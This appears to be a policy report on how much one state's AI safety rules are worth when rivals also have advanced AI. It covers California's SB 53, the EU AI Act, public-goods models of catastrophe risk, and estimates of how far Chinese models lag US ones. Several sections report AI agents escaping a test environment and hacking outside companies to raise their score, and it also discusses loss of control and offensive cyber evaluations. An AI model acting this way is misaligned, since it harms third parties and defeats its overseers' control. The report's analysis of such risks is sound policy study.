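# What One Country's AI Safety Measures Are Worth When Other Countries Also Have Advanced AI

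## What one-sided safety measures are and why other states matter

A one-sided, or unilateral, AI safety measure is a rule or restraint that one state, or the developers within it, adopts without a matching commitment from others. California has such a rule for the companies that build the largest AI models, and the European Union, treated here as a single state, has another. Competitors in China and elsewhere may reach the same capability under different rules or none, so the measure's worth depends partly on people it does not bind.

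Suppose two states each run AI systems with a 10 percent chance, over some period, of causing a catastrophe that would reach every country. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent. If one state then makes its systems ten times safer, cutting their risk to 1 percent, the combined chance falls to 10.9 percent. That state has reduced the risk it creates by 90 percent, but the risk it faces by only about 43 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out a good deal. For example, the other state may get its systems only months later, and it may copy the safer design or hurry to exploit its rival's caution.

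The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. The *leader* is the state whose developers are at the frontier, a *follower* is a state whose developers reach the same capability later, and the *lag* is the time between the two. In December 2026 the United States leads and China is the main follower. *Proliferation* is the spread of a capability to more states or groups, through their own work or by transfer. An *open-weight model* makes transfer easy because anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

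Developers make a frontier model out of computing power, algorithms, data and skilled labor. During training, large numbers of specialized chips adjust the model's numerical parameters, or *weights*, until it predicts its training data well. Further training shapes it into an assistant or an agent. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cited estimates that the computing cost of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Each of these inputs can cross a border. Companies sell chips abroad, though the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of some chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Researchers publish algorithms and can take jobs abroad. Data is easy to copy, and a developer can also generate it with a foreign competitor's model for use in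 *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### Five kinds of measure

The most direct restraint is to slow development. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Neither California's law nor the EU's limits how fast a developer may make its models more capable, so a pause like this one is the company's own choice.

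Testing models and adding safeguards before release usually has little effect on the pace of AI development. The developer or an outsider checks a finished model for dangerous abilities, and the developer adds protections, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, has agreements to assess models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before public release. The companies take part voluntarily, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

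A developer can also protect its model weights. A thief who copies them gets the fully trained model and can run it without the monitoring that the developer uses on its own servers. Unlike most safety measures, protecting weights helps the leader keep its lead, though it makes the leader's work somewhat less convenient. Large developers in California must publish how they secure unreleased weights.

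Safety research covers methods for understanding, evaluating and controlling AI systems. America's AI Action Plan, the July 2025 federal strategy, calls for investment in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, although CSIS found few concrete details of how the administration would carry this out. Knowledge crosses borders easily, which is an advantage for safety research because others can adopt a published method for much less than it cost to invent.

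The remaining kind of measure is preparing defences, which limit the damage AI can do regardless of who built it. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human direction. The time between a capability appearing under restricted access and becoming available without restrictions is a *preparation window*. Software makers can use it to fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

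### Which measures bind, and whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company that deploys a new model must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time of release. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

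The law leaves most of the content of the framework to the company, so a developer can comply by setting itself a modest standard and meeting it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this as deliberate, with the state trusting companies to design their own practices, checking their claims, and collecting evidence for later policy. Events in 2026 showed some of the law's limits. SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Its loss-of-control category includes only cases that cause death or bodily injury. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including those for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated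 California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Only Illinois requires outside evaluation. An early version of the New York bill would have covered cheap models made by distillation, probably because of concern about the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 model, but legislators dropped the provision. All three states now focus mainly on the developers that spend the most.

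Europe's rules cover more models and carry larger penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that market a model in the EU must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure if it was trained with at least 10^25 operations. CSIS notes that in May 2026, estimates by the research group Epoch AI put three models above California's higher threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The EU's code of practice details how a company can meet these duties. Signing it is optional, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that declines must demonstrate compliance in other ways. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, while Meta had declined as of January 2026 and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not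 signed either.

The European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported. Enforcement has only begun, so it is unclear how hard the Commission will press an American company, let alone a Chinese one.

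The US federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding", with "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep those systems from hacking into others (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). In December the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) added dates. Each company is to form a safety team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards a month later (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The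 pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Company commitments have a longer history, and companies have a mixed record of keeping them. Twenty leading developers have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from May 2024. The Midas Project later graded the signatories on how well they had kept the commitments. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

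In practice, none of these measures can be enforced against a developer that trains and sells its models entirely inside another country. If that developer publishes its weights, people in California and Europe can still download them.

### Four kinds of harm

*Loss of control* means an AI system acting against its developers' and users' intentions in ways they cannot stop. OpenAI's agents gave a limited example of unintended action in July. In the extreme case, nobody anywhere could shut the system down, and it would matter little to the rest of the world which country it came from.

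*Misuse* means deliberately using AI to cause harm, here by private groups such as criminals and terrorists. SB 53 shows how lawmakers distinguish misuse from loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, if a model did one of several things. The harm is misuse if the model gave expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and loss of control if the model evaded its developer's control. The definition also covers a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, which could be either, depending on whether a person set the model to work for that purpose.

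Hostile use by a rival state should be a separate category because a government can command its own developers. Safeguards that stop an ordinary customer from using a model to plan a cyberattack do not stop an army that has its own copy without those safeguards. California's law does not protect against this danger. It does not regulate foreign armed forces, and it expressly excludes the lawful activity of the US federal government.

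Other accidents stay in the country where they happen. A hospital's AI system might misread scans, or an AI agent at a power company might black out a city. The EU's list of serious incidents includes many such harms, including disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A state that prevents them keeps nearly all the benefit, whatever other states do, but it has to consider imported products. Ho and colleagues argued that national regulation may prove ineffective even at home because AI products and their effects cross borders. Unlike rules on domestic developers, rules on the use of AI avoid part of this problem because they apply to the hospital or the power company.

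### Two simple positions

Many people in the AI industry and in government believe that restraint by one state is useless or harmful because others will not follow. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. In the weaker version of the argument, someone else develops the same dangerous capability a little later, so the leader gives up its profits for nothing. In the stronger version, the world is worse off because less careful developers take the lead and a rival government gains the military advantage. American labs and policymakers fear this second outcome with China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap.

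Supporters of a slowdown accept much of this reasoning. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. They acknowledged that no single lab could realistically hold back alone, but concluded that states should coordinate rather than race. The argument is also much stronger against slowing down than against the other kinds of measure, because a leader that guards its model weights or repairs its software gives up very little of its lead.

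The opposite position is that a leader's restraint alone achieves most of the benefit. New dangers appear first at the frontier, where only a handful of companies have the computing resources, expertise and money to work, so rules for those companies address the newest dangers early. If followers depend on the leader's discoveries, slowing the leader also slows them. Both effects give defenders more time. California's legislature came close to this view in its findings for SB 53, where it wrote of risks from "the very most advanced" systems and of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

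The same findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need their own law. Governor Gavin Newsom went further in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor, and warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the largest ones or more so. His objection matters most for dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A follower reaches that level too, however far ahead the leader is by then, and the leader's rules do not apply to the follower.

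## Identify whose conduct decides each risk

A follower's arrival matters more for some harms than for others, and the economics of *public goods* helps sort them. A public good is something people can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from those who did not help provide it. A stable climate is one example, and freedom from a global AI catastrophe would be another. Such goods attract free riders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI capabilities but prefer to keep their own advantages. How much free riding weakens one country's safety measures depends on how the countries' efforts combine.

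### Three ways efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the community gets only what its smallest contributor provides, as when each member is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the *best-shot* rule, it gets what its largest contributor provides, and everyone else's effort adds nothing.

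Suppose three states put 9, 2 and 1 units of effort into some kind of protection. They get 12 units of protection if the efforts add up (summation), 9 if only the largest effort counts (best shot) and 1 if only the smallest counts (weakest link). If the most careful state raises its effort from 9 to 10, protection grows by one unit under summation or best shot but stays at 1 under weakest link.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a case of summation, because reductions count equally wherever they take place. The polio vaccines are a best-shot good, because an American charity paid for research whose results doctors now use around the world. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, since the whole effort fails if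 a single country does not eliminate it. The smallpox campaign cost about $100 million more than ordinary control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet it nearly failed.

Hirshleifer found that free riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more under the best-shot rule. A member who neglects one link loses the shared protection too, whereas a member who waits for someone else to invent a vaccine may benefit without contributing. But under the weakest-link rule, nobody has a reason to do more than the least careful member, which weakens the case for one-sided measures. Many real cases are less strict. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) analyzes "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help.

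### Which rule fits each harm

Misuse by private groups comes closest to the pure weakest-link rule. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model without effective safeguards, and will look for it. Barrett put defence against bioterrorism in the same class, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. Open-weight models are especially weak links because users can remove their safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell noted in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could do this by deleting a few lines of code.

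Still, a model is only part of what an attacker needs. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "misuse chain" in which someone acquires AI and other capabilities, uses them, and causes harm. A state can intervene at several points in this chain, for example by controlling the ingredients of a toxin even if a foreign model supplies the design. For common crimes such as fraud, the total harm also depends on the number of attempts, so removing one convenient tool may help even if determined criminals switch to another.

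Extreme loss of control also takes only one failure, but nobody is searching for the least careful developer. A leader that makes its own systems safer reduces the danger from them but not the danger from the follower's systems. Loss of control is therefore a weaker-link case, in which the least careful developer adds the most risk but every developer's care lowers the total.

The risk of hostile use by a rival state depends on the conduct of governments. Either of two armed powers can end the peace between them by attacking. *Why cooperate?*, Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods, has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", or agreement on what states ought not to do. A safety rule for the leading country's companies has little direct effect on whether a rival government attacks, though the rival may have less reason to attack if the leading country looks less threatening.

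Preventing domestic accidents is not a global public good, because the state that prevents them keeps the benefit. None of the four harms follows the best-shot rule, but some remedies do. For example, one state can pay for a method of controlling AI systems that every other state can then use. It is harder to say whether one state's safe AI could also defend the others.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risks of several futures in a way that fits this sorting. One future is light regulation, with many private developers and powerful open models. Another is a US national project that centralizes development and tries to stay ahead of every other country. The paper rates misuse as a high risk under light regulation and a low one under the national project, where fewer people would have the capability. It rates loss of control as a high risk in both, and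 war as a higher risk under the national project. These are the judgments of two researchers whose institute favors an international halt, but they illustrate that a measure can close off the weak links for misuse without making loss of control less likely.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Let pᵢ be the chance that developer *i* causes a global catastrophe during some period. The chance that it does not is 1 − pᵢ. If the risks are independent, the chance that every developer avoids a catastrophe is the product of these terms, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

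P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For the two states in the opening example, the formula gives 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) before one of them makes its systems safer and 10.9 percent (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) afterwards. The table extends the example to other numbers of states, again with invented figures.

| Number of states | Total risk, all at 10% | Total risk, one at 1% | Fall in percentage points | Share of total risk removed |
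|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 10.9% | 8.1 | 43% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 35.0% | 5.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 61.6% | 3.5 | 5% |

The fall in total risk equals the state's own reduction, 9 percentage points, multiplied by the chance that no other state causes a catastrophe. If each of four other states has a 10% chance of causing one, total risk falls by 9 × 0.9⁴, or 5.9 points. Other states' carelessness therefore shrinks the benefit, but would eliminate it only if they were certain to cause a catastrophe.

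The same measure looks better when judged by the chance of getting through the period safely, which rises from 81 to 89.1 percent with two states and from 59 to 65 percent with five. Both are a relative increase of 10 percent, and the increase would be the same with any number of states.

A state may find the improvement worth paying for even if every other state free-rides. Barrett argued that a country will probably provide an all-or-nothing public good if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as was true of the United States and polio vaccines. By a similar test, the careful state in the five-state example should act if the cost is below 5.9 percent of what it would lose in a catastrophe, which could justify a large expense. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" to states with enough resources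 and enough at stake to act regardless of what others do. It also warns that uncoordinated decisions by great powers may intensify a race.

A group of states can reduce the total risk much more than one state can. If four of the five cut their risk to 1 percent, the total is 13.5 percent, most of it from the fifth. If the fifth does the same, the total is 4.9 percent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly favors coalitions over single countries or companies for many AI risks. Coalition members do not need identical rules, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), but they need to attend to the gaps between their rules.

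### Correlated risks, unequal developers and the leader's head start

Developers who use similar methods may share the same flaws. In the extreme case, two states' systems have all the same flaws and would fail in the same circumstances, so the total risk starts at 10 percent instead of 19. The leader's improvement then lowers the total to 1 percent if the follower adopts it. Otherwise the total stays at 10 percent, because every flaw that the leader has fixed can still cause a catastrophe through the follower's systems. Shared flaws make it more important to find safety methods that others will copy, and they lower the value of precautions that stay inside one company.

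Barnett and Scher argue that AI researchers have no robust way to control the superhuman systems they are on track to build. If they are right, the risks are high and strongly correlated, and the leader may have no way to reduce its own risk to 1 percent except by not building such systems.

Developers also differ in how much danger they create. Suppose the leader's risk is 20 percent, because its systems are more capable and more widely used, and the follower's is 2 percent. The total is 21.6 percent. If the leader makes its systems ten times safer, the total falls to about 4 percent, but if the follower does so instead, the total falls only to 20.2 percent. The follower could equally be the more dangerous developer because it has weaker safeguards. With the figures swapped, the leader's tenfold improvement would lower the total by only 1.4 percentage points.

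The formula also ignores timing. Until a follower acquires a dangerous capability, the leader's conduct decides the whole risk from it. Suppose any state that has the capability runs a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe each year, and the follower gets it one year after the leader. If the leader cuts its own annual risk to 1 percent, the risk to the world in the first year falls by 90 percent. Over the first two years, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 27.1 to 11.8 percent, a little over half. Over ten years, it falls from 86.5 to 65 percent, only about a quarter. The leader's care matters most early on, and its later value depends on whether people use the extra time to prepare and whether the follower becomes safer too.

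The first atomic bomb is a historical example. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes how the physicist Edward Teller worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations that indicated it would not, and the first test confirmed this in 1945. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb four years later, so the care of one American team decided the matter for everyone. The risk was also perfectly correlated, since a test that left the atmosphere intact showed that others could safely repeat it. AI developers cannot reassure each other in this way, because another company's model may behave differently from their own.

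### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's main argument concerns the extreme case, in which one careless or malicious actor can cause a catastrophe. An atomic bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. He asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The US government might have banned research in nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would have discovered the method. Eventually many people would have been able to destroy a city, and some would have done it.

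Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

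The formula for independent risks also applies here, with individuals in place of states. Suppose one person in a million would use such a technology, and a single use is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent if 10,000 people have access, 63 percent if a million do, and above 99.9 percent if ten million do.

Bostrom thinks one actor's caution would do "basically nothing" against a weapon that anyone can make, or against damage that accumulates from many small contributions, as in climate change. It may not help much either if states have strong incentives to attack each other. It can help if a technology carries a hidden risk of accident and the cautious actor is the one about to set it off, but only if less cautious actors do not go ahead with the technology soon afterwards. He adds that a dangerous technology may at first require experts and special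 equipment. Screening the few people with access could then reduce the risk for several years and give others time to find a more lasting solution.

Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance does not improve. The disagreement depends on whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple and immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. Nielsen is not convinced by the argument that someone would have stumbled on one by now if they existed, because chance has explored only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and people who understand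 nature better can search in the right places.

Another objection is that inventions do not appear at random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that each technology grows out of earlier ones, so researchers could map the dangerous ones and governments could avoid them. He would also reduce the number of would-be destroyers by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes radicalizes many of them. But such a map would also help people who want to cause harm. And Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might lower the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, since a handful may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

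*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on protective technology instead. It argues that good enough vaccines or protective equipment could counter an engineered virus, and that a state able to watch everyone might itself become a source of catastrophe. One reader replied that inventing a defence is not the same as deploying it. The defence may have to work everywhere and all the time, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

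These objections weaken the case for worldwide surveillance more than they weaken the point about one-sided caution. If many people can obtain a capability, a few uses of it would be catastrophic, and it is hard to defend against, a state gains little lasting protection by restricting only its own developers. AI help with biological weapons may come close to this case. Barnett and Scher consider such weapons much easier to use than to defend against. AI help with cyberattacks is further from it because defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, as Anderljung and Hazell point out.

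### Harms that stay in one country

When a harm stays within one country, other states' carelessness does not reduce the benefit of that country's safety measures. Suppose faulty AI systems cause ten serious hospital accidents a year in each of two countries, and new rules in one country cut its number to one. Its patients get the full 90 percent reduction however many accidents the other country has. In the five-state example, the same improvement removed only 14 percent of the risk of global catastrophe.

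Ho and colleagues list privacy, bias and the distribution of AI's economic effects as matters for domestic rules. Domestic rules can also address some kinds of misuse. Several jurisdictions have introduced laws or voluntary frameworks on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of people who did not consent to them. A foreign model may still be able to produce the images, but the authorities can prosecute a local person who spreads them.

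Domestic measures can also be a first step towards international ones. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of nuclear safety, which national regulators developed first. The accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements in the United States and later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in a similar way. Blomquist and colleagues expect many measures against local AI failures to reduce global risks too. For instance, a government that tests AI agents before they can run its power grid may discover faults that would be far more dangerous in a more capable system. It has good reason to do the testing anyway, because a grid failure would leave its own citizens without power.

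## Measure how far behind other states are

The risk from a new capability depends only on the leading state's conduct until another state has the capability too. Estimates from 2026 of this gap between the United States and China range from six weeks to ten months. They differ mainly because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

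### Score gaps and time gaps

A lag is a length of time, but many news reports give a difference in scores instead. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

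A percentage like this does not show how many months the follower needs to catch up, and it depends heavily on which tests are used. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that assesses models, compared that Chinese model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the Chinese model scored 91.4 percent and the American one 95.5 percent. On a non-public test of translating software from one programming language to another, they scored 41.7 and 78.0 percent.

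The research group Epoch AI combines many such tests, or benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it, and a steeper slope helps the benchmark separate models near that level. Epoch chooses the values that best reproduce all the observed scores together (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150 points.

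If the leader's score rises steadily, the lag is the score gap divided by the leader's rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points should mean a lag of 8/14 of a year, or about seven months. But Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and best closed models from January to May 2026, and reported a lag of four months.

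Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for catching up. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the data. It counted an open model as caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This rule is generous because it only requires that the older model not be clearly better. When Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The rest of the difference probably arises because the frontier jumps with each new release instead of advancing steadily. Epoch also noted that 8 points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

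### Estimates of China's lag

The longest series, from Epoch AI, starts in 2023, and every frontier model since then has been American. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

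That analysis stops around the end of 2025. Epoch's later scores, which run to mid-August 2026, can be used to calculate how long Chinese developers took to pass particular American models.

| American model | Release | First Chinese model with a higher score | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 months |
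| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 months |

Several of these pairs are too close for the order to be certain. Still, the delays have not steadily shrunk, and by mid-August no Chinese model had passed GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in early March.

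The table measures lag forward from each American release. Most published estimates measure it backward, as the age of the American model that the best follower now matches. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, explains that only the backward-looking lag can be known for today's models, since the follower has yet to match the newest ones. The two lags can differ considerably. In July 2026 scaling01 placed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, level with American models that were 4.4 to 5.3 months old. scaling01 also extended the trends and projected that Chinese developers would need about 8.5 to 11 months to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A government considering a safety measure for a new capability needs the forward-looking lag, which it can only estimate, so it should expect some error in the figure.

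Several other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are a reasonable guide to China's position because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the most advanced American models are closed. Restricting the 17-benchmark analysis to Chinese open models gave almost the same results for the period since mid-2024.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind the best models in cyberattack skills. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag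 at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave less weight to the long attacks because it had fewer of them. It also cautioned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Later estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning in September 2026, measured using photographs of half-assembled furniture. In October, Epoch found that the best open model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown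 on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

Whether China is catching up depends on which of these series you use. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages and UK AISI's figures suggest the gap is shrinking. But Epoch's general estimate for open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and the 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap had been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Seven months, the average since 2023, is still a sensible central estimate for late 2026, with a realistic range of four to ten months.

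### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and some early scores suggested that China had caught up. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, though it beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. As scaling01 pointed out, none of the 35 measured cyberattack skills.

The British and American government testers examined those skills together and published their results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their first test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability and has to build an attack that exploits it. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker wants, which lets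 the attacker take over the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, and the leading American models scored 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage of any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives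 it a way into the network.

The network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so all of them would probably do worse against a well-run company. The testers also turned off the American models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, TechInformed reported, so the public can now use its abilities more freely than those of the better American models.

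The results also show how a moderate lag can look enormous. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the leader solves half of a set of hard tasks, a model 400 points behind would solve about 9 percent of them, and one 800 points behind about 1 percent. A follower that scores zero on the hardest stage is therefore not necessarily years away from solving it.

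### Biases in the estimates

Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. The 17-benchmark analysis found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily obtain. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it less than about two months behind. But CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on a software test that CAISI wrote itself. The gap may be even larger in real work, because closed developers have more business customers and can learn from how those customers use their models.

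Private tests also have problems, some of which exaggerate the lag. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faulty settings can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune its setup for them. These effects are hard to measure, but they are a reason not to take ten months as the true figure.

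The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. This is the source of the six-week figure. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index's weight. On Epoch's index, the lag was about three times as long.

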